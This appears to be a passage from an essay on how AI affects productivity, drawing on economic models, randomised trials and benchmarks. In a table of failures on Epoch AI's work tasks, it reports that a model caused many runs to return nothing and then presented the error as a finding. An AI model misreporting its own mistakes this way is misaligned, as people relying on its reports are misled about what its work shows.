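Reorganisation also distorts productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It buys new software and takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 90 units while the firm still pays 100 people, so its measured productivity drops by 10%. But if the new procedures are worth ten units, the firm is as productive as before, because the ten workers made something valuable that the statistics leave out. The next year all 100 return to production and make 112 units. Measured productivity rises by 24%, although the true improvement is 12%.

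In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) named the effect after the shape of the resulting error, which first dips below zero and later rises above it. They estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they attribute the other $2 million to installation costs and investments such as training and new procedures. But share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' enthusiasm, and technology companies had plenty of both.

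Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for hidden investment related to computers and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is a useful addition to growth but much smaller than the full point that Australia lost. To account for a slowdown after 2004, hidden growth would also have to be greater after 2004 than before, and the two figures don't establish that.

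The J-curve is easy to misuse as a forecast, because weak productivity can mean either that firms are investing in changes that will raise productivity later or that the technology isn't very useful. Telling these apart requires separate evidence about the investment, such as share prices or records of how staff spend their time.

### How much more useful computers became

Productivity figures support Chollet's contrast between chips, which improved exponentially, and computers, which became only incrementally more useful. Jones and Tonetti report that total factor productivity in the American computer and electronics industry grew 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, about a 46-fold increase. At its average rate since 1950, productivity in private business as a whole would rise 43% in 30 years. Even in publishing, the category that includes software, productivity grew only 1.8% a year. The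 software industry still depended on programmers to write its programs, however fast chips became.

The share of income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% to 3.0% after the dot-com boom. This suggests that extra computing on its own was worth less and less, but it supports Chollet less than it first appears to, because computers as a whole could still have been very useful. A share of income is price times quantity, divided by total income, so if people buy 100 times as much computing at a hundredth of the price, they spend the same amount as before. The price reflects what the last unit is worth to them, which can be very little even when the total is worth a great deal. Tap water takes a tiny share of household spending for the same reason.

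Free products make usefulness even harder to measure. When a driver replaces a $20 road atlas with a free map on a phone, GDP loses the sale of the atlas and gains a little advertising revenue, even though the driver has a better map. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work by Syverson that found such errors matter but are probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Free goods also existed before the internet, such as commercial television in the 1950s. Chollet was therefore right about measured productivity, but it is less certain that he was right about usefulness, because nobody has a reliable measure of it that goes back to 1992.

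### If automation had stopped in 1950

Slow growth in usefulness could mean that computers were approaching a limit, or that people kept having to find new work for them. Jones and Tonetti provide a way to examine this. They divide the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

growth = b + s × m,

where b covers improvements in people's own work and everything else that raises productivity generally, s is the share of costs that goes to machines, and m is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business since 1950, their estimates give

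−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year.

Almost all the growth comes from the machines. If machines had kept improving at the same pace but had never taken over a task that people still did in 1950, their work would have become ever cheaper. Because of weak links, its share of costs would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements in the machines would have added almost nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by about 12% over the period, when in fact it more than doubled.

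This strongly supports the idea of a bottleneck, since 73 years of better machines would have achieved little if people had used them only for the old tasks. It is equally strong evidence that people can remove bottlenecks, since the limit kept changing as machines took over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that removes half of them in roughly 40 years.

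The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.3. At 0.1 the loss is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. In an earlier set of slides, Jones and Tonetti tried halving ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation, and with σ at 0.5 the loss was 45%. They also assume that inventors would have improved the same machines at the same pace, though with automation frozen, some would surely have worked on helping people do the remaining tasks better. The safest reading is that new uses for machines account for a large part of growth since 1950, and quite possibly most of it.

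The same model offers another explanation for long delays. A firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper, so it saves almost nothing at first and more as the machine improves. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, their cost advantage takes 19 years to reach a factor of two. At the computer industry's rate of 9.5 points, it takes about seven. AI might not follow this pattern. If a new AI model can suddenly do a task for a hundredth of a worker's wage, the firm saves 99% immediately, provided that the output is good enough to use.

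### How far the precedents apply

Engineers spent decades working out how best to use the dynamo, which was no help in designing a new factory. Computers did help people plan, but somebody had to write a program for each job. An AI system might study how an insurance office handles claims, propose a better procedure, write the software for it and train the staff. That would shorten the delay that comes from not knowing how to reorganise, but it would do much less about delays caused by buildings and equipment that are still worth keeping, or by managers who don't want to give up their departments. AI could therefore spread faster through offices than motors spread through factories, but we can't estimate how much faster from two earlier technologies.

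Jones notes that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. None of these inventions produced a lasting acceleration, so perhaps AI won't either. He adds that they may have kept growth from slowing down, so each could have been very important even though growth stayed steady.

Five cases are a small sample. Laplace's rule, used earlier to estimate the bias of a coin, gives a one-in-seven chance of success after five failures and no successes. If we add steam power and count it as a success, because growth accelerated in the industrial era, the estimate rises to one in four. Both estimates depend on which technologies are included, and David and Wright complained in 1999 that lists of such technologies were already getting out of hand. The rule also assumes that AI belongs to the same set as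 the earlier technologies, which people who expect an explosion dispute.

The 2% trend can't extend far back either. If American income per person, now about $80,000 a year, had always grown at that rate, people 500 years ago would have lived on $4 a year. For most of the 10,000 years since farming began, growth in income per person must have been close to zero, and at some point it rose to a rate that nobody earlier would have predicted from experience. Growth has therefore accelerated sharply at least once, although it took generations.

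Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely about which stretch of history to consider and what path technology follows. People who extrapolate acceleration have a poor record. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, inferred a general law of accelerating progress, and predicted that the curve of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

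## Experiments on workers and firms using AI

Historical comparisons between firms, such as Brynjolfsson and Hitt's work on computers, can't easily separate the effect of a technology from the quality of the managers who adopt it. Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides which of 200 hospitals get new scheduling software, the two groups will differ in other ways only by chance. If the hospitals with the software then fill many more shifts, the software is almost certainly the reason.

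Experiments can also test how much context matters. Researchers can give people in the same job different AI models, which changes capability but not context. Or they can give every firm the same AI and randomly choose which firms also receive something else, such as training. Comparing AI's effects across settings is less conclusive, because settings differ in many ways and aren't randomly assigned.

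### Seven uses in one company

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments that a large online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The same technical team built all seven applications. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything raised sales by 16.3%. Better interpretation of search queries and AI-written product descriptions typically raised sales by 2 to 3%. The experiment in advertising found no detectable effect.

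They attribute much of this variation to what the AI replaced. Without the chatbot, shoppers had no live help before a purchase. The search engine already used machine learning, and people already did most of the work that AI took over elsewhere. AI added least where there was little room for improvement, as with the hospital that had filled 72 of its 80 shifts. The seven jobs also differed in other ways, so the existing service may not explain the whole range.

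Fang and colleagues estimate the combined gain at roughly $5 a year for each customer. Some of that money may have come from competing shops and could disappear once they adopt similar tools, much as lawyers gain nothing when both sides of a case become more productive.

### Programmers who knew their own code

Early experiments suggested that AI made programmers much faster. One found a 56% speedup, but the task was to write a very basic web server that passed tests the programmers could see, which didn't require understanding an existing program.

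In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on the real work of 16 open-source developers. The programs averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, each taking about two hours, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

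The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more giving instructions, waiting and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, and it slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. We would expect this if context limited the tools' usefulness, but Becker and colleagues warn that they had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably. In early tests on some of the same projects, AI agents working alone often got the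 main function of a change right but left out documentation or tests that the project required.

### METR's later trials

The findings above all concern the AI of early 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the method. The data covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for those ten (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). In a reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

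METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Many programmers now refuse to join a trial that forbids AI on half their tasks, especially since METR has cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

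Suppose this developer has one such task and nine ordinary two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time. All ten take 38 hours without AI and just over 19 hours with it, a saving of 49%. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial measures a saving of 4%.

The ten returning developers come closest to testing better AI in an unchanged context. The original group of sixteen was 19% slower with AI in early 2025. By the end of the year, these ten were still working on open-source projects they already knew, and were probably faster with AI. The obstacles METR had identified, such as large programs and unwritten knowledge, therefore did not set a fixed limit on how much AI could help. The size of the change is very uncertain, because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly and the second trial missed the tasks on which AI helps most.

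METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of reluctant volunteers, because everyone uses AI and does the same task. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

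This doesn't mean that their program ran 1.8 times as fast, because a slightly better result can correspond to a large saving of time if each further improvement is harder to find. The task also comes with most of its context, since everyone knows what to improve and can measure success by timing the program. The pilot is evidence that better models still speed people up on work like this, but not that they would speed up a developer maintaining a million lines of old code as much.

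AI can also speed up people's work more than it raises the value of what they produce. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had misjudged the effect of AI in the first trial.

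### From faster coding to finished software

Customers can't use code until somebody has checked and released it. Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School examined the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, AI agents that write code alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 65%, but increased software releases by only 20%.

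The formula for partial speedups can produce the same result. If coding becomes 8.4 times as fast and nothing else changes, output rises by 20% when coding makes up 19% of the work:

1 / (0.81 + 0.19 / 8.4) ≈ 1.20.

This share is plausible, since Narayanan thinks writing code is about a third of an engineer's job, and releasing a product also involves people who aren't engineers. But lines are a poor measure of useful code, which probably grew much less than 8.4-fold. If so, coding would have to be a larger share of the work.

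In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for the bottleneck in records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often. Neither Chen and Stratton nor the GitHub researchers could assign AI at random, so firms that adopted it early may differ from the rest. Still, their results are consistent with Anthropic's experience of human review slowing down its engineers.

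Managers at another company tried to remove this bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

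AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised each user's output by 46%. When they compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, one method gave about 14%, which was not quite statistically significant, though they think this understates a gain that grows with use. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI struggled with large, mature programs, although the newer code also used more modern programming languages.

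The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The company turned to AI for much of the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. The company therefore removed much of the review bottleneck in less than a year, though it may have let through more hidden faults as a result. The researchers had no data on service failures or on the value of the additional code.

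### An AI agent in customer service

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested an AI agent that dealt with customers directly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 680,676 customer-service chats from August 2024, involving 647 workers. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent on routine problems and dealt with everything else themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without it.

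Chats became 3.2% shorter on average (p < 0.001). Wang and colleagues detected no overall change in customers' ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem. On the routine problems that the agent could attempt, chats became 16.8% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

These routine problems made up only 5.8% of all chats. Even if the agent had solved every one of them instantly, the average chat would have become only about 6% shorter, assuming that routine chats were as long as the others. The agent also saved time on chats it never touched. Workers with less routine work switched away from their other customers less often, and finished those chats 1.8% sooner with slightly better ratings. Weighting each saving by its share of chats gives

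0.058 × 16.8% ≈ 1.0% and 0.942 × 1.8% ≈ 1.7%.

By this rough calculation, more than half of the total saving came from people giving more attention to the work that AI couldn't do. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the value of unlimited software doesn't include this kind of gain.

The table compares chats that the agent began with similar chats that people handled alone.

| Who finished the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
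|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| A worker, after software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
| A worker, after software detected an upset customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |
| A worker who chose to step in before any alert | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |

Wang and colleagues matched these chats on characteristics such as the type of problem and the customer's history. The coin toss did not decide which chats went wrong, so the table is weaker evidence than the overall results. Still, the table suggests the timing of the handover matters. Workers who took over from an upset customer wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought the chat was beyond saving. Alibaba could try to fix this by alerting workers earlier or building a better agent. Chat length is also an imperfect measure of labour, because workers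 usually dealt with about three customers at once.

### Teaching firms where to use AI

Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning suspected that many firms gain little from AI because they don't know where to use it. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), they tested this idea on 515 start-ups in an international training programme. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random half also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business skills, so the two groups had the same AI but differed in what their founders knew about using it.

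*AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the experiment, describes the extra teaching as a one-hour workshop each week. One case study was about a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. Another showed how a firm had used AI to build several prototypes at once.

The 255 firms that studied these cases found 2.7 more uses for AI than the 260 others, an increase of 44%. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The additional tasks were mostly internal, such as building products and financial models. The firms held no more customer interviews or investor pitches than the others, which suggests that AI did little to speed up work that depended on people outside the firm.

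The revenue figure is the least certain of these results. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, preregistered their main measures: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary measure. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, about 25 in each group, so a few successes could have greatly affected the estimate. The paper appeared less than six months after the workshops ended, too early to report survival.

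The firms that received the extra teaching also wanted 39.5% less outside investment. Kim and colleagues measured this by asking founders how much they expected to raise. One of the case studies was about a company that had used AI to delay raising money, so some founders may have lowered their plans because of that example, before they knew how much AI would save them.

Despite these doubts, the increase in AI uses is strong evidence that lack of knowledge was holding the start-ups back and that cheap teaching could partly fix this. Start-ups can apply what they learn unusually easily because they have few old routines to replace. A large insurer might find just as many uses for AI and still need years to change its computer systems and jobs.

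### An AI adviser for small businesses

Good advice doesn't help everyone who receives it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 over WhatsApp, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

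Otis and colleagues detected no average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average out to a gain of only 2.5%, which is easy to miss when small firms' income varies so much.

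The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but followed different suggestions. The entrepreneur's judgement was therefore part of the context that determined how useful the AI was. This limit might weaken if the AI knew more about each business and so made fewer bad suggestions, or if entrepreneurs learned to recognise the bad ones, but the experiment didn't test either possibility.

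### Longer periods and newer models

In the programming studies, the amount of code people produced rose much more than the amount of finished software. Among the start-ups, revenue rose far more than the number of tasks. This difference may be because the founders had learned to change how the whole firm worked, but new firms' revenue is also erratic and can double from a very low level. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment in which large, established firms reorganise around AI.

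Such an experiment would have to last much longer than those in this section. At the software company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues estimated that developers submitted 1.51 times as many pull requests after three months of using AI and 1.99 times as many after nine. A three-month trial would have found only about half of the nine-month gain. Part of the later increase may have come from better models that Anthropic released during the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of these models from that of longer use.

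In a short trial, the temporary dip of the J-curve can also look like a lack of value. And if only a few firms in a market have AI, a trial can't show what happens to their profits when all their competitors have it too.

By the time researchers publish a trial, the AI they tested is often obsolete. Alibaba tested its agent in August 2024, and the analysis appeared in May 2026. A newer agent might handle far more than the 5.8% of chats that this one handled. The finding that workers gave more attention to their remaining customers is more likely to last, at least until AI can handle those customers too.

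Some newer experiments vary the context directly. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial that Harvard researchers registered for February 2026, compares ways of developing AI agents inside a large company, including building them with local knowledge. It was due to last only ten days. Researchers could learn more from the start-up experiment by repeating it with each new generation of models. If AI became good at finding its own uses within a firm, the gap between companies with and without the extra workshops would shrink each time.

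## Tests on self-contained problems and on real work

Researchers can run a standard test on a new model within days of its release, while a trial on workers or firms takes far longer, so tests are better for finding out whether a limit changes as models improve. If context matters, models should do better on fully stated problems with answers a computer can check than on work that depends on unstated goals and local knowledge. Recent results mostly fit this pattern, but some of the lowest scores came from work where the model had nearly all the information it needed.

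### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. In mid-2024, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published the same month, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part.

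AI has also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, and the previous record for a whole year was four. OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes 722 AI-written papers that OpenAI released in one night in October. They contained more than 372 full or partial proofs of open problems, and each proof took about three hours of computing.

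Cheap checking is a large part of the explanation. Epoch AI also keeps a list of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One of them asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. Now suppose that a model succeeds on only 2.5% of its attempts at some problem, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

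1 − 0.975ᵏ,

which is 92% for 100 attempts. With an automatic checker, the 99 or so failures cost only computing time. If a person had to read all 100 attempts, it might be quicker to do the work without AI.

Mathematicians had also supplied much of the context in advance. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who lists them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each. The problems that papers mention most often come with even more context, because generations of mathematicians have written down what a solution must show and which approaches fail.

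### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, leaves out some of this context. Each environment is a small game with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels.

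The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to the software company MindStudio. Comparing the two scores is therefore close to an experiment on context, because the model and the games stayed the same while the model's access to its earlier reasoning changed. This access seems to have added about 37 points, though the setups may differ in other ways too. In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. Missing context was a bottleneck in this case, and engineers could remove it by changing the software around the model.

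ARC-AGI-3 also shows that models can cope with unstated goals if they can experiment freely. A wrong move in a game does little harm. A new employee who tried to discover a hospital's priorities by trial and error would do real damage before learning them, so success in these games may not carry over to such jobs.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, created it with the company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects of 23 kinds, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional labour. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's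 *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges were far too generous.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

The early score of 2.5% is weaker evidence that context limits AI than it appears, because the projects are self-contained. The model works from a client's brief and files, so it needs little knowledge of the client's business. According to a reader's comment on Epoch AI's newsletter, 45.6% of the early failures were below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The Decoder's examples include a faked render, which should have been computed from a 3D model. Knowing the client better would not have fixed a broken file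 or a faked image. A lack of capability therefore probably explains most of the original gap between mathematics and freelance work.

Some of the later improvement came from outside the models, because the Center for AI Safety gave the newer ones better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and manage a long task. An automation rate of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers, because the index leaves out much of what they do. Freelancers have to find clients, help them decide what they want and revise the work when clients change their minds.

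### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI built another test from tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Models have to gather context and use tools, and reviewers grade the results against the standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the full standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

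The table sorts the main failures from both rounds by whether more context would probably have helped.

| What went wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers in an experiment that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models | Capability, since its own results contained the evidence of the mistake |
| Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style | Capability, since it had the context and used it badly |
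| Models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better human work | Capability, in the form of poor judgement |
| Models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments | Either, since staff also know what Epoch has the time and money to do |
| Models reused existing ideas | Either, since they may not have known what Epoch would consider new |

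Most of these errors look like poor judgement, and a comparison between models supports that reading. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Both models faced the same tasks, so context can't easily explain the difference. Fable 5.2 seems to be better at something the benchmarks barely measure.

Capability and context are hard to separate fully, because finding context is itself a skill. A good new employee who doesn't know the house style asks a colleague or looks at old charts. Epoch could test which matters more by giving the same model each task twice, once with only the assignment and once with a file of past projects, reviewers' comments and advice from staff. It could then give a newer model only the assignment. If adding the file improved the results more than switching to the newer model did, missing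 context would be the greater limit. If the newer model without the file did as well as the older model with it, better models would be finding the missing context themselves or making up for it.

### Whether the gap is closing

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen at a fairly steady rate when measured as the odds of success, p / (1 − p). Odds are a better measure here because a percentage can't keep doubling. The odds rose about 7.3-fold in the nearly eight months from the first results to Fable 5, and another 3.7-fold in the next five months or so. In both periods they doubled roughly every two and a half to three months. At that rate the best model would complete 90% of the projects by about September 2027.

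Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and they would also fit a curve that levelled off at 70%. But they rule out a ceiling near the 2025 level. Within about a year, the scores showed that any limit context places on AI is at least 16 times higher than 2.5%.

Epoch's test is harder to interpret because its pass mark doesn't reflect partial progress. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability q, the chance that it meets all ten is q¹⁰.

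| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be getting their points from the easy ones. Still, the calculation shows how the share of acceptable work can stay near zero through years of progress and then rise quickly. An observer in the early years could easily mistake the low share for a permanent limit.

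A model that sometimes fails can still save time, but only if its work is quick to check. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability p, that checking its work takes a fraction v of the time needed to do the job, and that a person redoes every failure from scratch. The expected time, as a fraction of the time needed to do the job, is v + (1 − p), so the model saves time only if p is greater than v. At a success rate of 2.5%, almost any checking would have taken longer than the model saved. At 41.3%, using the model saves time if checking takes less than about two-fifths as long as the job.

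Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch has already partly automated that step and removed it from the test. This makes later results look worse than they are. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, models will keep failing every task that remains, however many others they can do. A fixed set of tasks would measure progress better.

These tests support a lag more than a ceiling, and scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. But even Epoch's tasks take place on a computer, in a small organisation that writes down much of what it knows. A test of AI in a hospital or a government ministry would need to include confidential information, office politics and decisions whose results take years to appear.

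### The mathematicians' objection

AI has improved faster in mathematics than in almost any other field, yet many mathematicians think this is harming their discipline. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). More than 7,200 people had signed within five days.

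When only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a good sign of new understanding, because somebody had to invent the ideas and explain them to others. AI can produce a solution without that understanding. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long but contains little of the usual explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Mathematicians also learn from problems they never solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him understand later lessons.

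Terence Tao, one of the signatories, fears that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he adds that even a rumour about someone's research can set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas secret. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70% of 268 early-career mathematicians thought a career in the field had become less likely for them since mid-July, while only 9% thought it more likely.

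Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the declaration's ranking of goals. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand mathematics and work on problems for that purpose. Others, including Gowers, care more about solving problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He doesn't think either group is wrong.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and the proof of one famous classification runs to thousands of pages, too many for any individual to fully absorb. He sees formally verified AI proofs as another tool for mathematicians. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters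 most. But he points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from AI's proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the model's main technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is only one case, but it shows that AI can produce more than verdicts of true or false.

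The time it takes to read the proofs is probably not the main problem either. If a specialist needed three months to understand each of the 372 proofs that OpenAI released in October, all of them would take 93 years. Thousands of mathematicians could share the work, although only a few might be qualified to read any particular proof. It would be harder to replace the training that students get from unsolved problems, or their reasons for entering the field.

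Under both formulas for usefulness given earlier, with and without a ceiling, more capability never makes software less useful. The medallists describe a case in which more capability could make it less useful, at least for mathematics as a profession. But much of the harm they describe depends on how companies use their models. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $15–20 million on computing for a problem with a $1 million prize, after rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. The company was paying for a demonstration of its model. It could instead spend the money on explaining existing proofs, or agree with mathematicians to leave some problems for students.

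## Records of adoption, output and productivity

Claude Fable 5.2 can match a paid professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but it is useful only on the projects people give it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world, though far fewer have handed over a large part of their work to AI.

### How widely and how deeply people use AI

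In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, and they thought the early surge came from curious people trying it out. OpenAI's user total has since grown sixfold, so any slowdown was temporary. Their stronger objection is that the number of people with access to AI matters less than how long they use it and what for.

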